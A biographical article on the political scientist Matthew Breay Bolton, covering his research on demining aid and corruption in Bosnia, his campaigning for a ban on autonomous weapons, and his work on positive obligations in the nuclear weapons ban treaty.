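# Matthew Breay Bolton: Political Scientist and Disarmament Campaigner at Pace University

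## Education, aid work and research on mine clearance, 2001–2011

Matthew Breay Bolton is a disarmament campaigner and professor of political science at Pace University in New York, where he co-directs the International Disarmament Institute. He works on the harm that landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and military robots do to civilians. He was on the team of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. According to his Pace University faculty profile, *Matthew Bolton*, he has written six books, including *Political Minefields*, on automated violence. He shares his name with two other writers, one who wrote the activists' guide *How to Resist* and one who studies antisemitism.

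### Terms and forums

Most of Bolton's work falls under humanitarian disarmament, an approach to arms treaties that starts from the harm weapons do to people and the environment, such as when a farmer steps on a mine years after a war has ended. Older arms control focuses on the military balance between states, including how many missiles or tanks each side may safely hold. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, in *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), adds that humanitarian treaties come from an inclusive process involving survivors and campaigners, and that they provide for remedy as well as prevention.

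Two treaties serve as the models. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa Convention, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and trade of anti-personnel mines and requires its members to clear their minefields. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area, many of which fail to explode on landing and then lie in the ground like mines. Both treaties contain positive obligations, which are duties to repair harm rather than bans on using or owning a weapon. These include clearing land and victim assistance, which covers medical care, rehabilitation, and social and economic support. By the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's count, 94 states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines under the 1997 treaty, and 32 have finished clearing their land. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left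 that treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security.

Campaigners now want similar law for autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which, once activated, use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They propose a standard of meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand and decide each use of force well enough to answer for it.

States discuss autonomous weapons in two forums. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members have met on the subject in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up the rest, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic accuses Russia of doing so. The other is the First Committee of the UN General Assembly in New York, which handles disarmament and international security. States vote there, so no single country can block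 a resolution, though Assembly resolutions do not bind states as treaties do. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to complete their discussions of a possible instrument.

### From aid work to the London School of Economics

Bolton earned a BA in history and religion at Graceland University in Lamoni, Iowa, in 2001, then combined aid work, freelance journalism and study. The record of this period consists mostly of biographical notes, which authors usually supply themselves. According to a profile by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars he later joined, he did aid work and reporting in 16 countries and worked on mine action programmes of UNICEF, Counterpart International and Handicap International Belgium. Mine action covers clearing mines, teaching people about the danger, helping survivors,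 destroying stockpiles and lobbying for bans. By 2010 he had worked in Iraq, Afghanistan, Bosnia and Sudan, and three of these countries became the cases in his doctoral research. His first book, published in 2006, was a biography of the missionary and humanitarian Charles D. Neff.

Bolton completed a master's degree in development studies at the London School of Economics (LSE) in 2005 and stayed for a doctorate in government, submitting his thesis in December 2008 and receiving the degree in 2009. His supervisors, Mary Kaldor and Vesna Bojicic-Dzelilovic, had written together about Bosnia's "abnormal" economy, in which people who grew rich from the war kept their power in business and government after it ended. Researchers had already asked whether food aid and refugee relief strengthened such people, but hardly any had asked this about mine clearance, which looked like a technical job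 with an obvious benefit.

### Corruption in Bosnian demining

Bolton first wrote about the question in a report on Bosnia, where foreign donors had paid for mine clearance since 1996. He was still a doctoral student when he wrote *Bosnia's Political Landmines* (Bolton and Griffiths, 2006) for Landmine Action, a British organisation, with Hugh Griffiths, who investigated organised crime in the Balkans. They interviewed officials, journalists and deminers, most of whom stayed anonymous, and printed only claims confirmed by two reliable sources, one of them published or official.

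Their main allegation concerned the Demining Commission, the country's highest authority on clearance in the late 1990s. They wrote that its three members, a Bosniak, a Serb and a Croat, each acted as patron of a demining company from his own ethnic group. The companies were SI/OKTOL, UNIPAK and DECOP. The brother of SI/OKTOL's director was deputy head of an office that administered World Bank demining money, and an early Serb commissioner, Radislav Ilic, was the brother-in-law of UNIPAK's owner, Radomir Kojic. RONCO, an American contractor, acted as an intermediary between the foreign donors and all three firms, which it hired as subcontractors. Bolton and Griffiths also cited the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, which had noted allegations that companies paid kickbacks, buried meat on test sites to distract their rivals' detection dogs, and re-laid mines on land that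 competitors had cleared.

Some of this was already public by 2006. In October 2000 the High Representative, the international official overseeing Bosnia's peace settlement, had dismissed all three commissioners, citing "misuse of office" and conflicts of interest. Two Bosnian publications reported that $6.7 million was unaccounted for, and the World Bank never funded demining in the country again. The newer part of the report covers the funding that continued. Bolton and Griffiths estimated that UNIPAK won about $1.8 million of work between 1999 and 2003 through a Slovenian-based trust fund, including about $1.3 million from the United States. The fund stopped giving UNIPAK work only after the European Council barred Kojic from the EU in July 2003 for his connections to the network hiding Radovan Karadzic, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader whom the Yugoslavia tribunal wanted for war crimes.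 American and British officials told Bolton and Griffiths that they had not known of those connections before 2003. RONCO had left Bosnia in 2000 complaining of a "smear campaign", and its president said in 2006 that the company no longer had the "institutional memory" to comment.

Bolton also compiled accident figures for 1999 to 2004, leaving out earlier years because the reporting was poor. Private companies were the cheapest in 2003, charging an average of $1.61 per square metre, compared with $2.25 for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and $2.82 for government teams. But the companies found fewer mines in the ground they cleared, which suggested that they were taking easier jobs. By Bolton's count, they also had more accidents, both per mine found and per square metre cleared. Working on nearly empty ground would raise the first rate but lower the second, so it does not by itself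 explain why the companies did worse on both.

Accidents seemed to depend on how an organisation was funded. Local NGOs that bid for contracts like companies also had many accidents, while international NGOs funded by grants did not. Bolton and Griffiths argued that competitive tendering pushes bidders to work faster and more cheaply, that some firms even paid deminers by the square metre, and that a weak state cannot punish those who cut corners. This is plausible, and UN accident inquiries from the time describe such pressure. But it is still a correlation across a small number of organisations, which also differed in training and management. Bolton and Griffiths themselves warned that the way officials chose and tendered the tasks might partly explain the pattern in task difficulty.

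People who had run the programme defended it on practical grounds. David Rowe, a former UN adviser to Bosnia's mine action centre, said he would judge a firm like UNIPAK by its clearance work and use it until somebody closed it down. Larry Crandall, formerly of RONCO, conceded that some local partners were "thugs" but argued that donors who waited for better ones would leave the mines where they were. This is a serious argument, since delay leaves people living beside minefields. Bolton and Griffiths answered it with the example of Norwegian People's Aid, an NGO with roots in the labour movement that had been among the first to start work in 1996. It surveyed who would benefit from each task, to avoid clearing "the back garden of the mayor of Sarajevo", as its manager put it, and refused to let politicians choose its sites. It took on difficult ground and had a low accident rate. At least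 one organisation had therefore started early and avoided corruption, though it had a patient donor, the Norwegian foreign ministry.

The paper was less favorable about the American remedy. It reported that officials had described an unofficial blacklist, kept by the US embassy in Sarajevo, of firms with links to the Karadzic network. The State Department denied that the list existed. In August 2005 an American diplomat told one of the paper's authors that a company called MEDECOM would get no more US money, but the company began a US-funded project in Serbia that same month. A prosecutor later told a Bosnian court that Ilic had signing authority both at MEDECOM and at the firm inspecting its work there.

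Before the report came out, Bosnian police arrested Kojic on 23 August 2006, and Ilic surrendered four days later. Investigators suspected them of money laundering, tax evasion and abuse of office. In a leaked cable, the US Embassy in Sarajevo (2006) told Washington that Kojic's arrest had led it to review the demining it paid for. Its staff travelled the country for a week and heard allegations of "systematic and pervasive fraud" at every stop. Inspectors said their superiors had told them to declare clean land mined so that somebody could win a contract to clear it, and that they were under pressure to pass shoddy work as safe. The cable supports the report's larger claim that dismissing the three commissioners in 2000 had not ended the corruption, but it is not evidence that the report changed American policy, since the embassy gave the arrest as its reason for the review.

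### Two ways of paying for clearance

For his doctorate, Bolton widened the comparison to two donors and three countries. In *Governance & Post-Statist Security*, Bolton (2008) compared American and Norwegian aid for demining in Afghanistan, Bosnia and Sudan. He traced the aid from policy-making in the two donor governments to the work in the field, then to the price, speed, safety and quality of the clearance, and finally to its effect on the peace. He called his method a comparative ethnography and drew on interviews, observation, documents and performance data.

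Bolton's theory starts from the political scientist Mark Duffield's argument that networks of public and private bodies were taking over from states in providing security. Bolton thought that Duffield lumped very different networks together, so he separated two "ideal types", simplified models to compare with real cases. In a strategic-commercial complex, military-minded public agencies hand authority to private contractors, and the result protects a select few, either a great power's citizens or a client. In a human security-civil society complex, public agencies work with NGOs and social movements under humanitarian norms and try to protect everyone, especially the most vulnerable. He accepted that real networks overlap. American demining aid came close to the commercial type and Norwegian aid to the humanitarian one.

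Bolton found that American programmes, which put work out to tender among companies, cleared land faster and more cheaply, but less safely and to a lower standard. Norway's long-term grants to NGOs produced slower, more expensive work, but it was safer, of higher quality and better targeted at the places where people most needed it. A Norwegian diplomat told him the official reasoning was that NGOs have "a stronger sense of idealism" and care less about the bottom line. Bolton repeated this in a newspaper summary, Der Standard's *Landmine clearance revealing differences in US and Norwegian approaches to insecurity*. He also argued that the contractors had ties to the war economy and "may have contributed" to breaking up the state's monopoly on force, while Norwegian-funded groups tried to build institutions open to all sides. His caution about the contractors' effect is justified because,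 although accidents can be counted, there is no way to test how the Sudanese peace would have gone with different deminers.

The United States and Norway differ in much besides their contracts, a weakness in the design that more fieldwork would not have fixed. The United States was a great power fighting in Afghanistan at the time, while Norway was a small state with few strategic stakes in any of the three countries, and their deminers may have faced different ground and deadlines. Bad results under American funding could therefore come from tendering, strategic haste or both. The Bosnian figures help a little because they compare ways of funding within one country. In *Goldmine?*, a paper on the Afghan programme, Bolton (2008) nevertheless welcomed some commercial involvement while setting out its risks.

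I.B. Tauris published the research as *Foreign Aid and Landmine Clearance* in January 2010. In the decade since the Ottawa treaty, governments had spent more than $3 billion on dealing with mines and other unexploded weapons. The publisher quotes several favourable reviewers. David Keen, an LSE specialist on war economies, praised the fieldwork and the warnings about "cut-throat" tendering. Kristian Berg Harpviken, director of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, wanted the book to be required reading in the sector, and Kaldor called it ideal for policymakers. These are book-jacket endorsements, and Kaldor had supervised the thesis, so they are weak evidence of how a hostile reader would judge the argument. Harpviken's carries somewhat more weight because he knew the subject at first hand. In *Humanitarian mine action and peace building*, he and Skåra had already called it "problematic" to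 assume that clearing mines necessarily builds peace, and Bolton's case studies added some detailed evidence for that doubt.

### Middle powers, NGOs and the cluster munitions ban

Bolton's thesis covers Norway's role in lawmaking as well as its role as a donor, and he next wrote about the lawmaking with Thomas Nash. Nash had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, the alliance of NGOs behind the 2008 treaty. Their article, *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy* (2010), examines how medium-sized wealthy states and campaigners obtained a ban that stronger governments did not want.

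The campaign against cluster munitions began in the CCW, where talks on autonomous weapons would later stall. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, Human Rights Watch made the first call for a global moratorium at a CCW meeting in December 1999, and several NGOs and the Red Cross kept up the pressure with field research. The CCW produced no ban. The Broker's *Bottom-up arms control* recounts how Canada and Norway had earlier set up their own forum outside the UN to negotiate the landmine treaty, then presented the UN with the result. Norway launched a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007. In May 2008 more than 110 states agreed the text in Dublin, and Human Rights Watch claimed a good share of the credit for the treaty. Britain and other NATO members came to support it despite what Human Rights Watch (2008) described as American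 pressure on allies to undermine it.

Bolton and Nash attribute the outcome to a division of labour between states and NGOs. States can take part in negotiations, pay for meetings and lend diplomatic support, while NGOs can gather evidence in the field, supply technical expertise, lobby governments and get press coverage. Neither can force a great power to act, so the coalition has to persuade. Bolton and Nash argue that it should reframe the debate, publish credible data and shift the burden of proof, so that governments wanting to keep a weapon must show that it is acceptable. For cluster munitions, that meant arguing about civilian casualties before military usefulness.

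Bolton and his co-author also argue that NGOs contribute most when they present a united front, let affected people lead and keep some independence from their donors. The last condition is awkward because, in the same model, friendly governments supply much of the money. The article studies a success, and one of the architects of that success co-wrote it. It can show how such a coalition worked once, but not how often others have tried the same thing and failed. The treaty also did not bind the United States, Russia or China, none of which joined. Bolton and his co-author would answer that a ban also changes what countries outside the treaty can do without embarrassment, but that stigma is much harder to measure than the number of signatures.

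In 2011 Bolton joined the political science faculty at Pace University in New York City, where the UN General Assembly's First Committee meets. He later became a full professor.

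## The campaign against killer robots, 2012–2021

Bolton took up the issue of military robots through people he knew from the cluster munitions campaign. His co-author Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes had set up Article 36, a British NGO named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether a new weapon is legal. Landmine campaigners were already following military robotics by March 2008, when New Scientist reported on their interest. In 2009 a group of academics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro, founded ICRAC to press governments to limit armed robots.

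### The 2012 call for a ban

In March 2012 Article 36 called for an international ban on fully autonomous armed robots. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Bolton, Nash and Moyes asked governments to draw a "red line" at fully autonomous targeting. They wanted it to cover everything from anti-vehicle landmines, which remain legal, to the most complex systems then in development. They accepted that missile defence might need to be considered separately. A missile-defence battery may have only seconds to react, and it fires at objects rather than people.

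Bolton's CV describes this as the first such call by an NGO. Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* makes the same claim but acknowledges that scientists and scholars had established ICRAC three years earlier to push for a prohibition. Slides from a June 2013 event at ASU College of Law also list ICRAC's Berlin meeting of October 2010 under the heading of a ban on killer robots. The idea is therefore older than Bolton's text, and the CV is right only if ICRAC was not yet an NGO, which is arguable. ICRAC called itself an NGO by 2013, but Bolton later wrote that it had begun as a scholarly collective and became a more conventional organisation as it took up diplomacy. The 2012 text names several of ICRAC's founders, so Bolton and his co-authors did not hide their debt to the group.

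In October 2012 Article 36 and other NGOs, many of which had worked on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, met in New York and agreed to work together for a ban on autonomous weapons. The next month Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which Article 36 considered the first detailed case against the weapons by a civil society organisation. In a directive issued around the same time, the US Department of Defense asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not rule out autonomous weapons.

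ICRAC and Article 36 were founding members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Article 36's *Killer Robots* notes that the NGO's staff also belonged to ICRAC. Bolton was a member of ICRAC and an adviser to Article 36, but he was not the campaign's founder.

### Lobbying in New York and Geneva, 2012–2015

Bolton's CV lists him as ICRAC's membership secretary from 2012 to 2019, and ICRAC confirms that he held the post and represented the group at CCW meetings. But the first treaty he tried to influence was the Arms Trade Treaty, which restricts weapons sales to governments and groups likely to commit atrocities with them. The first negotiating conference broke down in July 2012, when the United States, Russia, China and others asked for more time. Before the second, in March 2013, Bolton and Wim Zwijnenburg of the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi wrote a short brief on "futureproofing"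 the draft. They asked for five changes so that the treaty would cover robotic and unmanned weapons.

Negotiators did not make all five. The final text lets later conferences review new developments in weapons and amend the treaty by a three-quarters vote, so one objector cannot block an amendment. In a post for ICRAC that April, Bolton wrote that it would be "disingenuous to overstate ICRAC's impact", and claimed only that the brief had helped frame the discussion. His evidence was that Amnesty International and the Holy See's delegate had adopted the word "futureproofing". That shows people read the brief, but not that it changed any votes. He also pointed out that the treaty would govern only the trade in weapons, not which weapons could exist, so anyone worried about autonomous weapons would need to seek a separate ban.

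The campaign for a ban went public on 23 April 2013, a day after 60 representatives of 33 NGOs met to plan their strategy (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). On 24 April, The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, published an op-ed by Bolton that Mines Action Canada lists as "US must impose moratorium and seek global ban on killer robots". He asked the US to halt its own programmes and support a treaty. The UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions also wanted countries to adopt moratoria.

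On 5 June Bolton brought some 20 people to Pace for a symposium on robotic weapons, with a $7,500 grant from the Verizon Foundation. ICRAC's *The Politics of Killer Robots* reports that the participants discussed how robotics was changing weapons, what the effects would be, and what restrictions should follow. The event issued no demand. Sharkey argued for a ban, saying that robots could not tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Others spoke on American drone strikes, the design of robots, and the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. Bolton said that intellectuals had a responsibility to help renew the old constraints on killing "for a digital age". Cayman Mitchell, a Pace undergraduate who later wrote about ICRAC with Bolton, also spoke.

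On 29 October 2013, Bolton read a statement to the First Committee on how disarmament forums work, on behalf of Article 36 and other NGOs, 11 of which had endorsed it. In it, he objected to states abusing the consensus rule and to the exclusion of NGOs, women and survivors, and asked for disarmament "driven by the needs and rights of people most affected by armed violence". The statement was not about autonomous weapons, but in the same session Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on them on behalf of the campaign.

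Two weeks later, on 14 November, Bolton spoke for ICRAC at the CCW in Geneva. It was the group's first statement in an official diplomatic forum. He offered the members' technical help, cited a call for a ban by more than 270 computing and robotics experts, and urged governments to make "meaningful human deliberation and control" the basis of any future policy. The members were considering a draft mandate for talks, and ICRAC attached four written requests:

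- The talks should cover all autonomous weapons, because "less-than-lethal" ones can also cause unnecessary suffering and machines that attack only equipment can still set off a conflict.
- They should also cover existing automated weapons, and not only "emerging technologies".
- A formal group of governmental experts should meet, in place of an informal meeting.
- The meeting should last five days, not three.

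The next day, states agreed to hold their first meeting, a four-day session on 13–16 May 2014. It was informal and still limited to "lethal" autonomous weapons systems, and the formal group of experts did not meet until 2017. But the campaign had put the subject on a treaty body's agenda within seven months of its launch. By ICRAC's count, 44 states had spoken publicly about autonomous weapons since May 2013.

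Bolton next took the issue to students. He advised Pace's Model United Nations team, and in spring 2015 students simulating the General Assembly at a large New York conference passed resolutions on killer robots. According to ICRAC, he had told them not to treat the exercise as "a meaningless game", because a strong statement from students could count as an expression of public conscience. Under an old principle of the laws of war, the "dictates of public conscience" protect people where treaties have no specific rule. The resolutions are weak evidence of public opinion, because they came from a simulation and Bolton was among the people who had briefed the students.

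The real diplomats met again in Geneva that April, and Bolton delivered ICRAC's closing statement on the 17th. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* records that 90 states attended and 58 gave their views. Most of them supported further talks, and some openly backed a pre-emptive ban. No state said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was not yet calling for a ban, but its arms specialist Kathleen Lawand said the campaign had been "very effective" in raising awareness. Her comment is outside evidence that the campaign as a whole raised awareness, but it does not show how much ICRAC or Bolton contributed.

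In 2017 Bolton co-edited *The Humanitarian Impact of Drones* with Ray Acheson, Elizabeth Minor and Allison Pytlak. An armed drone usually has a human operator who decides when to fire, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Article 36 had long advised campaigners to treat remote-controlled weapons as a separate but related problem.

### The landmine comparison

Bolton's main contribution to the debate is the argument, which he and his co-authors made in 2012, that automated killing is already old. A landmine responds with force to a signal, the pressure of a foot, and an armed robot would do the same when a shape appears on an infrared sensor. In either case, nobody decides that this particular person should die. Weapons that work this way can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians, so they have done great harm to civilians. Bolton and his co-authors concluded that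 the objection to mines also applies to robots, and that what matters is "the automated violent response to a signal", however simple or complex the device.

Bolton pursued the history in *From Minefields to Minespace*, a 2015 article in the journal Political Geography. He studied how US Army field manuals on landmines, booby traps and improvised explosive devices described space to soldiers. A minefield had been a bounded piece of ground that an army could map and mark. He used "minespace" for a newer picture, in which a device might lie anywhere and the danger had no clear edge. The article helps his case because it shows automated killing spreading beyond fixed places well before anyone built a robot to do it. But manuals are better evidence of doctrine than of what soldiers did. Many improvised bombs are also set off by a person watching the road, so they are poor examples of weapons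 acting alone.

The fullest version is *Political Minefields*, which I.B. Tauris published in July 2020. In 2013 ICRAC announced it as a travelogue due out in 2014, and the publisher's web address for it then included a subtitle about the "hidden agendas" behind mine clearance. The finished book is subtitled *The Struggle against Automated Killing*. In an interview for Pace University, Bolton called it a political history of explosive traps, drawn from his time among deminers, survivors, soldiers and diplomats. He said he found the right voice for it after talking in Cambodia to Tun Channareth, a mine survivor who had urged negotiators in 1996 to remove the "landmines of their hearts".

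Bolton argues in the book that armies have turned to remote and automated weapons partly to avoid responsibility for violence, and that these weapons do not deliver the easy victories their makers promise. His 2020 summary for ICRAC gave two main examples. At El Alamein in 1942, Allied troops marched through the German minefields despite casualties and reused the mines they found. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped electronic detectors along communist supply trails. Vietnamese soldiers left bags of urine beside the "people sniffers" and played tapes of engine noise next to the microphones, so the bombers attacked places where there were no guerrillas. People, he wrote, are "too messy, unpredictable, clever, and tricky" for the assumptions in the software. Civilians live with the results for decades. Mines still maim Afghan children, and Lao farmers still risk hitting cluster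 bomblets with their ploughs.

These examples do not all support the same conclusion. The mines at El Alamein failed to stop the Allied army, but they badly delayed its tanks, which is a minefield's main purpose. In the Vietnam case, analysts at a base in Thailand read the sensor signals and sent the aircraft, so it is a weak example of autonomy. It is still a good warning about human control, because the analysts' only information came from the machines. The campaign uses the word "meaningful" to rule out that sort of supervision.

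### Objections to the comparison

A mine fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon only loosely. The definition in *Warfare* (2026), for instance, requires the weapon to select its targets as well as attack them. A pressure mine attacks without human intervention, but it is a stretch to say that it selects anybody. Anti-tank mines that use sensors to pick their targets come closer. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes them as having autonomy, "albeit crude", and notes that the Ottawa Convention leaves them legal. Bolton and his co-authors admitted in 2012 that the link between mines and robots "may seem stretched". The sensor mines suggest that the difference between the two is a matter of degree, which is roughly what Bolton and his co-authors were claiming.

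However, a pressure plate cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, while a system that classifies images might at least be able to hold its fire. Some opponents of a ban even expect machines to do better than people. Human Rights Watch (2020) recalls that when the debate began in 2013, one roboticist predicted that robots would behave more ethically than human soldiers, and others observed that a machine would not commit rape. In work quoted by The Daily Signal, Steven Groves held that advanced weapons are "fully capable of complying with the law of armed conflict". Callender (2017), in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, cited experts who thought autonomous systems would often do better than humans in defensive roles. Both articles are by opponents of a ban, and neither establishes how a machine would perform among civilians. They do point to a gap in the minefield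 record, which cannot show how a weapon behaves when it can tell some targets apart.

Minefields are good evidence of what happens when nobody can switch a weapon off, but they are weaker evidence about a weapon that operates for an hour over a battlefield. Much of the harm Bolton describes comes from weapons that stay in the ground after a war, such as the bomblets that aircrews dropped on Lao fields. A robot that runs out of power, or that its owners recall, need not leave that danger behind.

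Bolton has two replies, one practical and one moral. The practical reply draws on the Vietnamese soldiers' tricks: an enemy will study whatever a machine is built to detect, then imitate it or hide it. Better sensors make such tricks harder but do not obviously end them, and an enemy who learns to look like a civilian to a machine puts real civilians in danger. The moral reply is that people should make the decision to kill. In 2012 Bolton and colleagues wrote that distinguishing soldiers from civilians is "a determination for human beings to make", even if they sometimes do it badly, and in the 2020 book he quotes Asaro's claim to a "right not to be killed by a machine". Unlike the practical reply, this one would apply even to a perfectly accurate robot, but it means accepting some deaths that a more accurate machine might have prevented. Article 36 had seen the danger of relying on the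 technical case, and advised campaigners not to tie their opposition too closely to what robots can or cannot do.

Some governments opposed any new law. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes Britain's position that countries need only carry out the legal reviews of new weapons that existing treaties require. The NGO replied that Britain had taken similar positions early in the debates on landmines and cluster munitions, both of which it later agreed to ban. This precedent shows that governments can change their minds, but it doesn't show that legal reviews are inadequate. Bolton again argues for treaties by pointing to the stigma they create. He told Pace University that governments which never signed the landmine and cluster munitions bans had still moved their policies closer to the norm and paid for clearance and aid to survivors.

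Jeff Abramson gave the book a short, friendly review in *November 2020 Books of Note*, an Arms Control Association column (Abramson and Bugos, 2020). He wrote that Bolton did not hide his place in the humanitarian disarmament movement but "maintains a critical distance", and that he often acknowledged the dilemmas of frightened belligerents. Abramson also praised Bolton's admission that his presence in affected countries as a white Western man had "not been unambiguously helpful". He did not examine whether mines and robots are alike enough for the book's argument to work.

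### Studying his own group

Bolton also studied the campaigners. With Sarah Njeri and Taylor Benjamin-Britton, he edited *Global Activism and Humanitarian Disarmament*, a volume of essays on campaigns like the ones he had worked in. In its chapter on ICRAC, *When Scientists Become Activists*, Bolton and Mitchell (2019) ask how a small group of intellectuals moved so fast from academic obscurity to the centre of a global campaign.

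Bolton and Mitchell argue that the academic and political processes in ICRAC's work "co-constituted each other", meaning that each shaped what the other became. They reject, in ICRAC's case, the common view that researchers establish the facts and politicians then decide what to do about them. ICRAC's scholars persuaded diplomats to take up their concerns, and the diplomacy in turn changed ICRAC. In a process Bolton and Mitchell call "gentrification", a loose collective that had cared a great deal about its own process came to resemble an ordinary civil society organisation.

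Both men had taken part in what they were studying. Bolton was ICRAC's membership secretary for most of the period, and Mitchell had spoken at the 2013 symposium and helped to organise it. This gave them access that an outsider would have struggled to get, but also a reason to think well of the group's influence. The claim that ICRAC persuaded the diplomats needs the most caution, because Human Rights Watch, the UN special rapporteur and the American directive all drew attention to the subject within about six months of one another. The finding about gentrification is easier to trust because it does not flatter the group, and because Bolton was part of the change he describes, having asked the CCW for longer meetings and a better mandate.

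### Systems to ban and systems to regulate

By 2020 Bolton was losing patience with the CCW talks in Geneva. He accused the big military powers of "running down the clock" under the consensus rule to protect their weapons research, and called for new law to keep force under meaningful human control. In a 2021 paper for the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German foundation with ties to the Social Democrats, he divided autonomous weapons into systems that states should ban and systems that they should regulate. The ICRC, which had earlier declined to seek a ban, took a similar position in May 2021, when it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the rest.

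The division eases a problem in the 2012 call, which applied one red line to every kind of weapon and had to leave missile defence as an open question. With two categories, a system that shoots down incoming rockets could remain legal under strict limits on where and how long it runs, while one that targets people could not. But governments would have to agree on which category each weapon belongs in. The anti-vehicle mine, which Bolton wanted banned from the start, shows how hard that could be, because it was designed for use against tanks but a bus can also set it off.

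## The International Disarmament Institute and the nuclear ban treaty, 2012–2024

Bolton did most of his lobbying on killer robots while teaching at Pace, which hired him as an assistant professor in 2011 and promoted him to associate professor in 2016 and full professor in 2021. His first book there, *Occupying Political Science* (2013), which he edited with three colleagues, was about the Occupy Wall Street movement.

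### The institute

The International Disarmament Institute opened at Pace in 2016. On its website, it describes itself as an academic centre for education and research on disarmament policy, "only two express subway stops" from UN headquarters. It also claims a "Track Two" role, bringing diplomats, campaigners and scholars together outside official negotiations.

Accounts of the institute's founding differ. Bolton's 2022 CV lists him as founder and director, while later CVs list him as co-founder and co-director. The other founder is Emily Welty, who directs Pace's Peace and Justice Studies programme. Gentile (2024) writes in *A Race to Disarm*, an article for the university, that the two founded the institute with support from Dyson College, Pace's school of arts and sciences. In 2017 the institute's website named only Bolton as director, so the change to co-director probably reflects a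 change in who ran it. The later account of the founding is easier to believe because it gives Bolton less of the credit. Welty also had her own contacts as vice moderator of the World Council of Churches' Commission on International Affairs and chair of its working group on nuclear disarmament.

Much of the institute's work is undergraduate teaching. Students in Bolton's course on the global politics of disarmament follow the First Committee, and some intern with the NGOs that lobby it. According to the International Disarmament Institute (2018), Pace students volunteered almost 470 hours with 12 such organisations in the autumn of 2018. In October 2023, three Pace students delivered statements to the Committee, asking for more young people in disarmament talks, attention to gender, and a cyberspace free of warfare. *Submission for 2025 UNSG Report on youth, disarmament & non-proliferation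 education* (Bolton and Welty, 2025) also lists side events, a workshop for UN staff, and written submissions on Indigenous inclusion, nuclear testing in the Pacific and the rights of people with disabilities.

Nearly all of this information comes from Pace. The university's website quotes one outsider, Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, who said Pace faculty had been "very constructively engaged" in UN disarmament processes and had helped to monitor negotiations. Acheson knew the work well but was hardly neutral, having edited the 2017 book on drones with Bolton.

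The institute's early work included the Arms Trade Treaty. Bolton had campaigned for the treaty with Control Arms, an international coalition of NGOs, and had written the "futureproofing" brief on robotic weapons. States adopted the treaty in 2013, and officials then had to check weapons transfers against its rules. In 2016 the UN gave Bolton a grant to train government officials in East Africa to implement the treaty, and the project ran into 2017. This was closer to his old aid work than to campaigning, since the governments needed practical help with an existing law.

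### What the campaigners asked for in 2017

Bolton's CV dates his work as an ICAN campaigner from 2014. ICAN and supportive governments were then trying to get nuclear weapons banned by treaty, as earlier campaigns had done with mines. *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or Much Ado About Nothing* (2017), a legal assessment, describes how three conferences on the weapons' humanitarian impact, in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna, led to UN working groups and then to a vote by states on 27 October 2016 to open negotiations. The negotiations took one week in March 2017 and about three more in June and July. Their rules allowed voting, unlike the CCW's, so the nuclear-armed states could not block the talks.

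Bolton belonged to ICAN's Positive Obligations team, which wanted the treaty to require governments to help people living near old test sites. A plain ban on nuclear weapons would have done nothing for them. In a report written before the talks and summarised by the International Disarmament Institute, Bolton sorted the duties in earlier weapons treaties into three groups. The first were duties to repair harm through victim assistance, clean-up and warnings to people at risk. The second were duties to promote the treaty by persuading more states to join and educating the public. The third were duties to help other states with both. He insisted that all of these belonged in the new treaty's legally operative articles, where they would bind governments, as they did in his examples from existing law.

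He made the argument again that March in an op-ed, *The Case for Positive Obligations in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, and on a UN panel with Bonnie Docherty of Harvard's human rights clinic. In June the conference accepted a summary of his research as an official working paper, according to the International Disarmament Institute's *Report on Strengthening Positive Obligations in the Nuclear Weapons Ban*. This did not mean that the conference endorsed his recommendations. Bolton also chaired a side event on the draft, where Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 asked for provisions that would have states condemn violations and educate the public. In *Victim assistance and environmental remediation in the nuclear ban treaty* (2017), Article 36 also asked that people with similar needs get help without discrimination.

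The final text, which the Centre for International Law reproduces, grants a good deal of this.

| What Bolton and his allies wanted | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|
| A duty to assist victims | Article 6 says each party "shall" provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to affected people under its jurisdiction, and provide for their social and economic inclusion |
| No discrimination between victims | Article 6 requires assistance "without discrimination" |
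| Environmental clean-up | Article 6 requires "necessary and appropriate measures" on contaminated land |
| International help | Article 7 requires parties "in a position to do so" to give technical, material and financial assistance |
| A preamble with more on victims, Indigenous peoples and gender | The preamble mentions all three |
| Duties to promote the treaty and educate the public | Article 12 has parties urge other states to join, but education appears only in the preamble |
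| Risk education | Article 6 does not mention it |

The team had the most success on repairing harm and the least on promotion. Education in particular ended up in the preamble, where Bolton had said it should not be. The preamble recognises the importance of education but does not require anyone to provide it.

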